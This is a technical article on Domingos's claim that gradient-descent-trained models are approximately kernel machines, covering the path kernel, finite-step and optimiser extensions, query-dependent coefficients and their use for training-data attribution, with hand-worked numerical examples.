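# Are gradient-trained networks kernel machines? The path kernel and training-data attribution

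## Kernel machines, gradient descent and the attribution question

The path kernel measures how similarly a machine-learning model treats two inputs over the course of its training. Domingos (2020) introduced it in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* to connect two families of models that look very different. A kernel machine stores training examples and predicts by comparing a new input, the query, with them. A neural network instead computes its predictions from its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and stores no examples. The connection bears on training-data attribution, the practical problem of tracing a prediction back to the training examples that influenced it.

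Kernel machines have a more settled theory than neural networks. Quanta Magazine's *A New Link to an Old Model Could Crack the Mystery* traces their use in machine learning to the 1960s. They became prominent after Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik, working at Bell Labs in the late 1980s and early 1990s, invented the support vector machine. It dominated the field until 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition competition and researchers moved to neural networks. A link between the two is appealing largely because the mathematics of kernel machines might then explain neural networks.

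### Kernels and kernel machines

A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that takes two inputs and returns a number for their similarity. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning*, start from a feature map φ, a rule that turns each input into a vector, possibly one with infinitely many entries. The kernel is the dot product of two such vectors:

K(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′)

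A kernel must be symmetric, so that K(x, x′) = K(x′, x), and positive semi-definite, which means that for any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any numbers c₁, …, cₙ, the double sum Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ cⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) is never negative. Because K(x, x′) is the dot product of φ(x) and φ(x′), this sum equals the squared length of the vector Σᵢ cᵢ φ(xᵢ), which can't be negative. Conversely, every symmetric, positive semi-definite function is a dot product under some feature map.

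The plainest example is the linear kernel, K(x, x′) = x · x′, whose feature map leaves the input as it is. It grows with the size of the inputs and turns negative when they point in opposite directions, so it measures similarity only in a loose sense. The Gaussian kernel is closer to the everyday meaning of the word:

K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / γ²)

The Gaussian kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth γ sets the distance over which it falls (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025, *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*). With γ = 1, the kernel's value is 0.37 for two inputs at distance 1 and 0.02 at distance 2. The feature map sends each input to a function, a bell-shaped bump centred on that input. The formula gives the dot product of two bumps directly, so nobody has to write them down as vectors.

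A kernel machine is a model of the form

f(x) = b + Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the training examples and aᵢ is the coefficient of example i. Authors differ in how much they ask of the parts. The strict definition comes from Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*: K must be a kernel in the full sense (symmetric and positive semi-definite), the coefficients aᵢ must not depend on the query x, and b must be a constant. Under these terms the training data fix one number per example, plus b, once and for all. A new query enters the formula only through its similarity to each stored example.

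Hofmann and colleagues give a simple example of a kernel machine. Their classifier averages the feature vectors in each of two classes and assigns a query to the class with the nearer average. Written as a kernel machine, it gives each of the n₊ positive examples the coefficient 1/n₊ and each of the n₋ negative examples the coefficient −1/n₋, and b depends only on the lengths of the two averages. The sign of f(x) gives the class.

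### What a fixed kernel buys

The coefficients in that classifier come from a fixed rule, but more often they come from an optimisation that looks for a function that fits the training data well without being too complicated. The search runs over a space of functions defined by the kernel, which contains all weighted sums of K(·, z) for any points z, together with the limits of such sums. For a kernel like the Gaussian this space has infinitely many dimensions, but the representer theorem reduces the search to n coefficients, one for each training input. The theorem applies when the quantity to minimise consists of a loss that depends on f only through its values at the training inputs and a penalty that strictly increases with the length (norm) of f in the function space. Every minimiser is then a weighted sum of the n kernels centred on the training inputs.

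In this space, f(xᵢ) equals the dot product of f with K(·, xᵢ). Any candidate f is the sum of a part built from the training-point kernels and a remainder perpendicular to all of them. The remainder is zero at every training input, so it cannot improve the fit, but it makes f longer and so raises the penalty. A minimiser therefore has no remainder.

All of this assumes a kernel chosen before training. Each kernel corresponds to exactly one function space, so selecting a kernel amounts to selecting the space, as Kanagawa and colleagues put it. Theorists can then use classical theory to study how smooth the functions in the space are and how fast the fitted function approaches the truth as data accumulate. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the predictions, finding the coefficients is also a convex problem, so any local minimum is a global minimum. Theorists can't rely on these results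 in the same way when the kernel is learned during training from the same data, because the space is unknown until training ends. This is why they took such interest in a 2018 result on idealised, infinitely wide networks, whose kernel never changes during training, as Quanta Magazine reports.

The theorem also describes only the minimisers of a penalised objective, not the weights that a particular training procedure reaches. This limits its use for neural networks, whose weights come from such a procedure.

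### One training step and its effect elsewhere

Gradient descent trains a network by reducing a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. For one example with input xᵢ and correct answer yᵢ, a common choice is half the squared error, ℓᵢ = ½(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², and the total loss L is the sum over examples. The loss derivative ℓ′ᵢ is the rate at which example i's loss changes as the model's output on that example changes. For half the squared error, it is the signed error f(xᵢ) − yᵢ, which is negative when the prediction is too low and zero when it is right.

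The gradient of the output, ∇f(x), is a vector with one entry per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the prediction at x would change if that weight alone moved. By the chain rule the gradient of example i's loss is ℓ′ᵢ ∇f(xᵢ), and gradient descent moves the weights θ a small distance against the sum of these:

θ_new = θ − η Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)

The number η is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual variant for large data sets, uses a small random batch of examples at each step instead of all of them. If η shrinks towards zero while the number of steps grows to match, the path of θ approaches a smooth curve that obeys dθ/dt = −∇L, a limit called gradient flow. Theorists like it because they can replace sums over steps with integrals over time, although real training always takes steps of finite size.

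A model with two weights is enough to show how training on one example affects the prediction on another. Let f(x) = wx + c, where the slope w and intercept c both start at 0. The gradient of the output with respect to (w, c) is (x, 1), because increasing w by 1 changes the prediction by x and increasing c by 1 changes it by 1. Suppose we take one gradient descent step with learning rate η = 0.1 on the example x₁ = 2, y₁ = 3. The prediction is 0, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction is −3, and the loss gradient is −3 × (2, 1) = (−6, −3). The step moves the weights to w = 0.6 and c = 0.3.

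The prediction at x = 1, an input that played no part in the step, has gone from 0 to 0.9. The dot product of the gradients at the two inputs accounts for this exactly:

change in f(x) = −η ℓ′₁ ∇f(x) · ∇f(x₁) = 0.1 × 3 × (1×2 + 1×1) = 0.9

| Input x | Dot product with the gradient at x₁ = 2 | Change in the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.9 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.3 |

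At x = −0.5 the gradients are perpendicular, so the step doesn't change the prediction. At x = −1 the step moves the prediction in the opposite direction.

In *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) use this observation to define similarity for networks of any shape. They call two inputs similar if a small weight change that alters the output at one also alters it at the other. For a general network, the dot-product rule holds only to first order, with an error that shrinks as the square of the step. It is exact in the two-weight model because the prediction is linear in the weights.

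Even in this example, the dot product of the loss gradients only approximates the change in the loss on the query. Suppose the correct answer at x = 1 is 1. The two examples' loss gradients are (−6, −3) and (−1, −1), and their dot product is 9, so with η = 0.1 the predicted fall in the loss is 0.9. The loss actually falls from 0.5 to 0.005. The prediction exceeds the entire loss because the squared error is curved and the step was large. With η = 0.01, the predicted fall is 0.09 and the true fall is 0.086. The sign of the dot product is more reliable than its size. For small enough steps, the update lowers the loss on the test example if the dot product is positive and raises it if the dot product is negative, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

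Repeating the step over many examples and rounds adds up changes of the same form. The gradient (x, 1) contains neither w nor c, so the dot product xxᵢ + 1 is the same at every step and factors out of example i's sum. This leaves a single coefficient, aᵢ, which equals −η times the sum of the example's loss derivatives over the run and does not depend on the query. Since w starts at 0, the initial prediction is the same for every input and serves as the constant b. The trained linear model is therefore a kernel machine in the strict sense, with kernel xx′ + 1. Domingos credits the corresponding fact about the single-layer perceptron, an early neural network, to Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer (1964).

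The argument fails for a slightly different model, f(x) = uvx + c, whose slope is the product of two weights. Its gradient with respect to (u, v, c) is (vx, ux, 1), so the dot product of the gradients at inputs x and x′ is (u² + v²)xx′ + 1. This changes as training changes u and v, so it can no longer be factored out of the sum.

### Which training examples are responsible?

People who build or audit models often want to trace a prediction back to the training data, for example to find a wrong label or examples that an attacker planted to steer particular outputs. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, describe the aim of influence analysis as apportioning credit and blame for a model's behaviour among its training examples. The most common version of the task is to measure, as a single number, the influence of one training example on the model's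 prediction for one query.

"Responsible" can mean two things here, and *Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (Sundararajan and Krichene, 2022) presents both. The paper studies whether people whose data feed a recommender system get as much benefit as they give, which requires a measure of who helped whom. One measure compares a model trained on all the data with a model trained without example z. It subtracts the query's loss under the first model from its loss under the second, so a positive result means that the model did better with z. The two models' predictions for the query can also be compared, and the difference between them is the removal effect of z.

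Their other measure is defined over a single training run. Each time training uses an example z, the weights move and the query's loss changes. The contribution of z is the total of these changes. They measured it with TracIn, which scores examples by dot products of loss gradients.

The two readings can differ completely. If the training set of the two-weight model consists of two copies of the example (2, 3), training from zero to a perfect fit gives w = 1.2, c = 0.6 and a prediction of 1.8 at x = 1. The copies contribute equally to this prediction, 0.9 each. But training on only one copy gives the same weights and the same prediction, so each copy has a removal effect of zero. Both figures are correct. A hospital deciding whether to honour a patient's request for deletion needs the removal effect, which measures what would differ without the record, while a researcher reconstructing how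 the model arrived at 1.8 needs the contributions.

The two shares of 0.9 add up to 1.8, the whole change since the start of training. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), which introduced TracIn, makes this property central to its idealised definition of influence, in which training uses one example at a time and the scores of all examples sum to the total reduction in the query's loss. Removal effects are not guaranteed to add up in this way. They can also take a lot of computation, since finding them exactly for every example can require one retraining per example. In a large data set they are also hard to measure, because, as Sundararajan and Krichene point out, deleting one person's data may leave the model substantially the same, so that noise swamps the difference.

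Domingos claimed in 2020 that, in the limit of very small steps, the output of any model trained by gradient descent, whatever its architecture, equals its initial prediction plus a weighted sum over the training examples, where each term contains the path kernel between the query and that example. This was attractive for attribution because a sum with one term per training example looks like a list of the examples' shares of the prediction, available without retraining for deep networks as well as straight-line fits. Earlier attempts to explain a network's output by example had looked for training inputs close to the query in Euclidean or some other simple space, and Domingos argued that the path kernel identifies the space in which they should be compared. He also noted, directly after the proof, that his coefficients depend on the query, which the strict definition of a kernel machine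 forbids.

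## The path-kernel formula, derived and worked through

Domingos's formula extends the dot-product rule for a single gradient descent step to a whole training run. The dot product can change as the weights move, so the formula adds up the small effects along their path.

### The tangent kernel and the path kernel

The tangent kernel is the dot product from the one-step rule, taken at one setting of the weights. With the weights as they stand at time t of training,

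K_t(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

It is a valid kernel, with the gradient ∇f(x) as the feature vector of x. For a finite network, researchers also call it the empirical neural tangent kernel, after the 2018 result on infinitely wide networks.

The path kernel integrates the tangent kernel over the training run, from time 0 to time T:

K_path(x, x′) = ∫₀ᵀ K_t(x, x′) dt

This is a kernel too, because adding up kernels over time keeps them symmetric and positive semi-definite.

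Inputs that are far apart can still have a large path kernel. Domingos gives the example of the maxima of a sine wave. In the model a·sin(wx + c), the gradient of the output with respect to the weights (a, w, c) is (1, 0, 0) at every maximum, so the tangent kernel equals 1 for any two maxima, however far apart they are.

The path kernel also depends on the training data, because the data determine the path, so nobody can write it down before training. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2020) introduced the similarly named "neural path kernel", a different object that compares inputs by the paths they activate through a network's units.

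### Deriving the formula

Let the loss be a sum over training examples, L = Σᵢ ℓᵢ, and let the weights follow gradient flow, dθ/dt = −∇L. The prediction at a query x changes only because the weights change, so by the chain rule

df(x)/dt = ∇f(x) · dθ/dt

Substituting gradient flow for dθ/dt gives

df(x)/dt = −∇f(x) · ∇L

The gradient of the total loss is the sum of the examples' loss gradients, ∇L = Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ ∇f(xᵢ). Putting this in turns the right-hand side into a sum of tangent kernels:

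df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ(t) K_t(x, xᵢ)

At any given moment, the coefficients −ℓ′ᵢ(t) are the same for every query. The time derivative of the network is therefore exactly a kernel machine, as Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, point out. Integrating from 0 to T gives

f_T(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ ℓ′ᵢ(t) K_t(x, xᵢ) dt

where f₀ is the model before training. Up to here nothing is approximate. Under gradient flow the equation is an identity for any architecture, provided that the output is differentiable in the weights and the loss is differentiable in the output. Courtois and colleagues ask for a little more, two continuous derivatives in the weights, and so leave out networks with the common ReLU activation, max(0, s), which has a kink at zero.

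The term for example i, minus sign included, is that example's contribution to the change in the prediction at x. It is large if the example has a large loss derivative while its gradient lines up with the query's. For classifiers, Domingos uses the probability q that the model gives to the correct class as the output and −ln q as the loss, so the loss derivative is −1/q. This is about −1.1 when q is 0.9 and −10 when q is 0.1, so examples that the model gets badly wrong are weighted much more heavily.

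The formula doesn't yet look like a kernel machine, because the loss derivative sits inside the integral with the tangent kernel. Domingos separates them by multiplying and dividing each term by the path kernel:

f_T(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ K_path(x, xᵢ), with aᵢ = −∫₀ᵀ ℓ′ᵢ(t) K_t(x, xᵢ) dt / ∫₀ᵀ K_t(x, xᵢ) dt

This is his theorem. The coefficient aᵢ is the negative of an average of example i's loss derivative over the run, weighted at each moment by the tangent kernel. This weighting makes aᵢ depend on the query x. The initial model f₀(x), which replaces a kernel machine's constant b, also depends on x.

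Dividing by the path kernel adds no information and makes sense only where the path kernel isn't zero. The result is also only loosely an average, because the tangent kernel can change sign during training. Courtois and colleagues find the coefficients difficult to interpret and suggest stopping at the integral. The integral is enough for attribution, because it already gives one number per training example.

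### A model small enough to integrate by hand

We can work through the formula numerically with the model f(x) = uvx + c. We train it on two points, (1, 2) and (−1, 0), with half the squared error as the loss on each. The line through both points is x + 1. Training starts from u = v = √0.1 and c = 0, so the initial model is f₀(x) = 0.1x.

Write p for the slope uv. The total loss works out to (1 − p)² + (1 − c)². Gradient flow keeps u and v equal, since they start equal and the model treats them alike, so u² + v² is 2p throughout. The slope and the intercept then follow separate equations:

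dp/dt = 4p(1 − p), so p = 1 / (1 + 9e^(−4t))

dc/dt = 2(1 − c), so c = 1 − e^(−2t)

The slope grows slowly at first because u and v both start small, and the gradient for each is proportional to the other. At T = 1, the slope is 0.858 and the intercept is 0.865.

The tangent kernel is 2pxx′ + 1. Its coefficient on xx′ grows as the slope rises from 0.1 to 0.858. Integrating the tangent kernel over the run gives the path kernel, 0.925xx′ + 1.

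The query x = 2 lies outside the range of the training inputs. At time t, training point i changes the prediction there at the rate −ℓ′ᵢ(t) K_t(2, xᵢ). The table shows this rate over the course of the run, with products computed before rounding.

| Time t | −ℓ′ for (1, 2) | K_t(2, 1) | Rate from (1, 2) | −ℓ′ for (−1, 0) | K_t(2, −1) | Rate from (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 1.40 | 2.66 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
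| 0.25 | 1.37 | 1.93 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 2.80 | 2.57 | −0.18 | −0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.53 | 3.76 | 2.00 | −0.09 | −1.76 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 4.43 | 1.23 | −0.01 | −2.43 | 0.02 |

Over the first half of the run, the error at (1, 2) shrinks by more than half, but the rate hardly falls because the kernel doubles.

For most of the run, the model's prediction at the training point (−1, 0) is too high, because the intercept rises faster than the slope. The point's contribution to each update lowers that prediction by reducing the intercept and steepening the line. At x = 2, a steeper line means a higher prediction, and once the slope passes 1/4 this outweighs the lower intercept, so the point ends up raising the prediction there even though its own target is 0.

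Integrating the rates gives contributions that are straight lines in x:

- from (1, 2): 0.970 + 0.667x
- from (−1, 0): −0.105 + 0.091x

At x = 2 they are 2.304 and 0.078. Adding the initial prediction of 0.2 gives 2.582, the same value that the trained model 0.858x + 0.865 gives directly.

The path kernel between the query x = 2 and each training point is 2.850 for (1, 2) and −0.850 for (−1, 0). Dividing each point's contribution by its kernel value gives Domingos's coefficients, 0.808 and −0.091 respectively, which are valid only for this query.

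The contributions also depend on when training stops. If the run continues until the model fits both points perfectly, the prediction at x = 2 rises to 3, and the contributions become 2.808 and −0.008. The contribution of (−1, 0) changes sign because the slope overtakes the intercept shortly after T = 1. The prediction at −1 then becomes slightly too low, and from then on the point pushes the prediction at x = 2 the other way. The path kernel grows without limit as training continues, because the tangent kernel settles at 2xx′ + 1 instead of fading as the errors do. The coefficients shrink towards zero as the path kernel grows, which is another reason to work with the contributions.

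### What "approximately" covers

In practice, networks are trained in finite steps rather than by gradient flow, usually on small random batches, and often with a penalty on the weights and an optimiser more elaborate than plain gradient descent. Domingos argued that a smooth curve is still generally a good approximation, since the learning rate has to be quite small (he gives 10⁻³ as an example) to keep training from diverging. He left open how far the result holds outside that regime.

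**Finite steps.** Courtois and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over the K steps that training actually takes. At each step they expand the model's output to first order in the change of the weights and collect what is left over:

f_K(x) = f₀(x) − Σₖ ηₖ Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ(k) K_k(x, xᵢ) + O(Σₖ ηₖ²)

Here ηₖ is the learning rate at step k, and the loss derivatives and tangent kernels are evaluated at the weights from that step. They average the loss over the N training examples, which puts 1/N in front of the sum. They prove this for models with two continuous derivatives and a loss whose gradient is Lipschitz continuous, meaning its rate of change is bounded.

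For a linear model, the remainder is exactly zero. For f(x) = uvx + c, there is a remainder because each step changes u and v at the same time, and the first-order formula omits the product of the two changes. Ten steps with learning rate 0.1, which cover the same training time as before, give a prediction of 2.650 at x = 2. The initial prediction plus the first-order sum is 2.569, so the remainder is 0.081. With a hundred steps at learning rate 0.01, it is about 0.008. Bell and colleagues later eliminated the remainder by averaging the query's gradient over each step.

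If the total training time stays fixed, the sum of squared step sizes shrinks in proportion to the learning rate, in line with these numbers. But if the learning rate is fixed, the sum grows with the number of steps. In their first experiment, Courtois and colleagues took 10,000 steps of size 0.01, for which the squares sum to 1. The bound then guarantees very little, although the true error may be much smaller because the weights move less and less as the gradients shrink.

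The same paper extends the formula to networks with several outputs, such as one score per class. The gradient of the output becomes a matrix with one row per output, the tangent kernel becomes a square matrix, and the loss derivative becomes a vector. A training example can then affect the query's score for one class through its error on another.

Suppose training also minimises a regularisation penalty R(θ) that discourages large weights. The chain rule then gives an extra term, −∫₀ᵀ ∇f(x) · ∇R dt, which cannot be attributed to any training example. Domingos adds it to b. With the usual penalty, λ/2 times the squared length of the weight vector, the term in the running example is −λ∫₀ᵀ (2px + c) dt, which steadily pulls the whole line towards zero. This unattributed part of the prediction accumulates for as long as training continues.

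For stochastic gradient descent, Domingos multiplies each example's term by 1 at steps where the example is in the current batch and by 0 at all other steps. The path kernel then becomes random, because the path depends on which batches are drawn. He thought a similar result was likely for other variants of gradient descent but did not prove one.

### Momentum, RMSprop and Adam

In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) supplied such results for stochastic gradient descent and three widely used optimisers built on it. Two runs on the same data with different random batches end with different weights, so these results describe the expected output, which is the average prediction over all possible draws of the batches.

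Their proof for plain stochastic gradient descent starts by replacing the discrete weight updates with a continuous random process. This process follows the negative gradient of the full loss, as gradient flow does, with added random noise. The noise has the same covariance as the noise in the batch gradients, scaled so that it fades as the learning rate η goes to zero. An existing theorem bounds the error of this approximation. For any sufficiently smooth function of the weights, the expected values under the process and under the actual training differ by at most a constant times η, at every step up to a fixed time T.

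The next step is to differentiate the model's output along the random process. The ordinary chain rule doesn't apply to such a process, so they use Itô's formula, its counterpart for random paths, which gives three terms. The drift produces the familiar sum of loss derivatives times tangent kernels. The kicks produce a term that averages to zero, and the curvature of the output produces a correction proportional to η. Taking expectations leaves

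E[f_k(x)] = f₀(x) − E[∫ (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ K_s(x, xᵢ) ds] + O(η)

with the integral running along the random process up to time kη.

The result requires the loss and the output to be smooth in the weights, with derivatives that grow no faster than a polynomial. This again excludes ReLU networks and the absolute-error loss. Guo and colleagues note that a ReLU network is smooth within each region of weight space where the same units are active, but training may cross the boundaries between regions repeatedly, and they leave that case to future work. The result also assumes that every batch is drawn independently and uniformly at random, while training programs usually shuffle the data and work through it, so successive batches are not independent. Because T is fixed, the result doesn't cover training times that grow as the steps get smaller.

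A learning-rate schedule multiplies the integrand by a factor w(t) and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. The popular cosine schedule starts with large steps and ends with small ones, so it gives early training more weight.

Momentum moves the weights along a running sum of past gradients. At every step, the old sum is multiplied by a factor β before the new gradient is added. With β = 0.9, a gradient from ten steps ago still contributes about 35% of its original value. In the formula, an example's loss derivative and gradient at time s therefore affect the prediction at all later times t, with exponentially decreasing strength. The kernel compares the query's gradient at time t with the example's gradient at the earlier time s. Swapping the two inputs generally changes its value, so it isn't symmetric and isn't a kernel in the strict sense. As β approaches 0, the formula reduces to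 the one for plain stochastic gradient descent. Guo and colleagues give a remainder of order η for momentum as well.

RMSprop gives every weight its own step size by dividing each entry of the gradient by the root mean square of that entry's recent values, plus a small constant. The dot product in the tangent kernel then becomes a weighted one, in which weights with large or noisy recent gradients count for less. At any moment the weighted dot product is still symmetric and positive semi-definite. But the weighting depends on the gradients of the whole training set, so an example with large gradients shrinks the steps that all other examples cause, and the formula assigns none of this effect to that example. The remainder is of order η provided that (1 − β)/η stays bounded as η shrinks, where β is now the fraction of the running average kept at each step. The average must therefore cover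 more steps as the steps get smaller.

Adam's kernel combines the two. It compares gradients from two different times, as with momentum, and rescales every entry, as in RMSprop, with a further factor that corrects for the running averages starting at zero. Guo and colleagues obtain only a remainder of order √η for Adam, because the noise enters the running average of the gradients and Adam feeds it back into the weights with a larger prefactor than the other methods do. For η = 0.001, √η is about 0.032, some thirty times η, though the size of the remainder also depends on unknown constants. The theorem also requires both of Adam's decay rates to approach 1 as η shrinks. Practitioners usually hold the momentum decay rate at a constant such as 0.9, which doesn't satisfy this requirement.

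### The next term, and the spread of a single run

A remainder of order η is only as informative as the constant in front of it. In a follow-up paper, Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning*, work out the leading part of the remainder explicitly. They start with ordinary gradient descent and use a standard device from numerical analysis, a slightly altered flow that follows the finite steps more closely than gradient flow does:

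dθ/dt = −∇L − (η/2) H∇L + O(η²)

where H is the Hessian of the loss, the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the loss surface curves. Repeating Domingos's derivation with this flow gives the path-kernel formula plus a second sum over the training examples. The second sum carries a factor of η/2 and replaces the tangent kernel with

K_cur(x, x′) = ∇f(x)ᵀ H ∇f(x′)

which weights each direction in weight space by the curvature of the loss there. What remains is of order η².

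In the running example, while u and v are equal, the curvature of the loss along their common direction is 6p − 2, which is negative until the slope p reaches 1/3. Until then, the loss gets steeper as the weights move, so a finite step falls short of gradient flow because it uses the gradient at its starting point. Later the curvature is positive and finite steps overshoot. With η = 0.1, the ten-step run therefore has a slope of 0.436 halfway through, compared with 0.451 for gradient flow, and 0.879 at the end, compared with 0.858.

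The negative curvature also means that K_cur isn't always a true kernel. At the start of the run K_cur(3, 3) is −0.52, and a true kernel never gives a negative value for an input paired with itself. Guo and colleagues call K_cur a curvature-induced kernel, but in general it is a kernel only where the loss surface doesn't curve downwards.

Random batches add another term of order η, which depends on the covariance of the batch noise and on the curvature of the output at the query. In f(x) = uvx + c with u = v, the slope is u². Batch noise makes u vary from run to run, and the average of u² is larger than the square of the average u, so the noise raises the expected slope. This term contains no kernel between the query and a training example, so unlike the other two terms, it doesn't split naturally into one share per example.

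Jean-Michel Morel presented both sets of results, with a numerical check, in a June 2026 talk, *An Interpolation Perspective on Neural Network Generalization* (Morel, Guo and He, 2026). For gradient descent, the gap between the true output and the path-kernel formula shrank in proportion to η. After the curvature term was also subtracted, the remaining gap shrank in proportion to η². The pattern was the same for stochastic gradient descent over 20 independent runs.

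The stochastic formulas all describe an average over runs, but the prediction to be explained usually comes from a single trained model. Morel and colleagues show that, with high probability, the prediction of one run lies within a constant times √η of the expected prediction. The constant increases with the batch noise and the size of the output gradient at the query, and it grows exponentially with the training time T. For small η, this spread can be far larger than the order-η remainder in the formula for the mean. The expected contributions of the training examples may therefore describe a particular model less well than the remainder suggests. Finding the contributions in that model requires following the path its own weights took.

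## Coefficients that depend on the test point

Even under exact gradient flow, where the path-kernel formula has no remainder, the formula does not make the trained model a kernel machine in the strict sense. That would require a symmetric, positive semi-definite kernel K, a constant bias b, and coefficients that are the same for every query. The formula meets only the first requirement. Domingos's coefficients change with the query x because they weight the loss derivatives by the tangent kernel K_t(x, xᵢ). His bias, the initial model f₀(x), also changes with the query unless the untrained model gives the same output for every input.

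Several groups noted this dependence within three years. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine*, wrote that a model whose weights and bias are functions of the input can be much more complex than a typical kernel machine. Incudini, Grossi and colleagues (2022), in *The Quantum Path Kernel*, adapted the path kernel to quantum neural networks and made the dependence explicit by writing the coefficients as αᵢ(x) and the bias as α₀(x). Bell and colleagues list this dependence among the limitations their own kernel was meant to overcome.

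### What the form alone excludes

If coefficients may vary with the query, every function has the form of a kernel machine. Take any function g, any kernel K and a single training input x₁. Set b and all the other coefficients to zero, and let

a₁(x) = g(x) / K(x, x₁)

The product a₁(x) K(x, x₁) then equals g(x) wherever K(x, x₁) is not zero. The Gaussian kernel is never zero, so with that kernel the equality holds at every query. The function g could be a table of random numbers or a model trained on entirely different data.

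Fixed coefficients restrict a model's predictions far more than query-dependent ones. With a known Gaussian kernel and two training inputs, a kernel machine has three unknown numbers, a₁, a₂ and b. Its predictions at three queries will generally determine these numbers, and therefore every other prediction. If the coefficients can change with the query, the prediction at a new query could take any value, however many other predictions are known.

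The kernel can be chosen just as freely, because Domingos's multiply-and-divide step works with any function that isn't zero. In the running example, the training point (1, 2) contributes 2.304 at the query x = 2. Dividing this by the path kernel gave a coefficient of 0.808. Dividing it by a Gaussian kernel with γ = 1, which is 0.368 for these two inputs, gives 6.263. Multiplying either coefficient by its own kernel value gives 2.304 again.

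The theorem still has content, because Domingos gives a specific formula for the coefficients, and the integral behind it is an identity that a table of random numbers would not satisfy. But the only reason to divide by the path kernel rather than some other function is that the quotient then looks like an average of the loss derivative.

### When the average is not an average

The running example, f(x) = uvx + c trained on (1, 2) and (−1, 0) up to T = 1, is small enough to check this interpretation. The contribution of (1, 2) is 0.667x + 0.970 and its path kernel with the query is 0.925x + 1, so its coefficient is

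a₁(x) = (0.667x + 0.970) / (0.925x + 1)

| Query x | Path kernel with (1, 2) | Contribution of (1, 2) | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.850 | 2.304 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.97 |
| −1 | 0.075 | 0.303 | 4.04 |
| −1.2 | −0.110 | 0.169 | −1.54 |
| −2 | −0.850 | −0.364 | 0.43 |

The point's negative loss derivative falls from 1.90 at the start of training to 0.28 at the end, so a true average must lie between these values. The coefficient lies outside this range for queries between about −1.69 and −0.85. Near x = −1.08 the path kernel passes through zero and the coefficient diverges, towards plus infinity on one side and minus infinity on the other, although the contribution there is an unremarkable 0.249.

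The cause is a change of sign in the tangent kernel. For the query x = −1 and the training input 1, the tangent kernel is 1 − 2p, where p is the slope of the line. It is positive until p reaches 1/2, at t = 0.55, and negative afterwards. While it is positive, the steps on (1, 2) raise the prediction at −1 by a total of 0.381, mainly by lifting the intercept. Later the same point lowers that prediction by 0.078, because steepening the line now matters more. The weights in Domingos's average add up to 0.255 over the early period and −0.180 over the later one, which gives

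a₁(−1) = (0.381 − 0.078) / (0.255 − 0.180) = 0.303 / 0.075 = 4.04

The weights almost cancel in the denominator, but the numerator loses only a fifth of its early value. If the tangent kernel keeps one sign for the whole run, the weights can't cancel and the coefficient is a true weighted average. For (1, 2), the kernel keeps one sign for queries above −0.58 or below −5. The problem occurs at x = −1, which is one of the two training inputs, so it isn't limited to inputs far from the training data.

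The coefficients also don't rank training examples reliably. The path kernel of the other point, (−1, 0), is 1 − 0.925x, which passes through zero near x = 1.08. At exactly x = 1.08, this point has a coefficient of −6.4 but contributes only −0.006 to the prediction. The point (1, 2) has a coefficient of 0.85 and contributes 1.69, so ranking the points by the absolute size of their coefficients would put them in the wrong order.

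### The initial model as a bias

If the bias b may be any function of x, it too can carry part of the prediction that the kernel terms are supposed to explain. To rule this out, Bell and colleagues require the untrained model to give the same output for all inputs. They do this by setting the final layer's weights to zero, so that a classifier starts out giving every class the same probability. In the running example, this would mean setting u to zero and leaving v unchanged. If both were set to zero, the slope would stay at zero, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight.

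Alternatively, they suggest using a constant b equal to the average initial output over the training set, which introduces an error in the representation. For the initial model 0.1x, the average over the inputs 1 and −1 is 0, so the error is 0.1x, or 0.2 at x = 2.

How much this matters depends on where training starts. A network with small random weights usually has small initial outputs, which contain nothing learned from the data. In fine-tuning, f₀ is the whole pretrained model, and the formula divides only the change since then among the fine-tuning examples. Applying the formula to the change f_T(x) − f₀(x) removes the bias, but no similarly simple step removes the coefficients' dependence on the test point.

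### When the dependence disappears

If an example's loss derivative stays constant during training, it comes out of the integral. The two remaining integrals cancel, and the coefficient is −ℓ′ᵢ for every query. Bell and colleagues use constant loss derivatives as a sufficient condition for reducing their own formula to a single kernel machine. Squared error doesn't meet this condition, because its derivative is the prediction error, which training reduces. The hinge loss of support vector machines, max(0, 1 − yf(x)) with labels y = ±1, comes closer. Its derivative is −y until the prediction is on the correct side by a margin of 1 and zero after that, so the condition holds only until the first example reaches the margin.

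The dependence also vanishes if the tangent kernel changes only in overall scale, so that K_t(x, x′) = g(t) K(x, x′). Then K(x, xᵢ) cancels and leaves

aᵢ = −∫ ℓ′ᵢ(t) g(t) dt / ∫ g(t) dt

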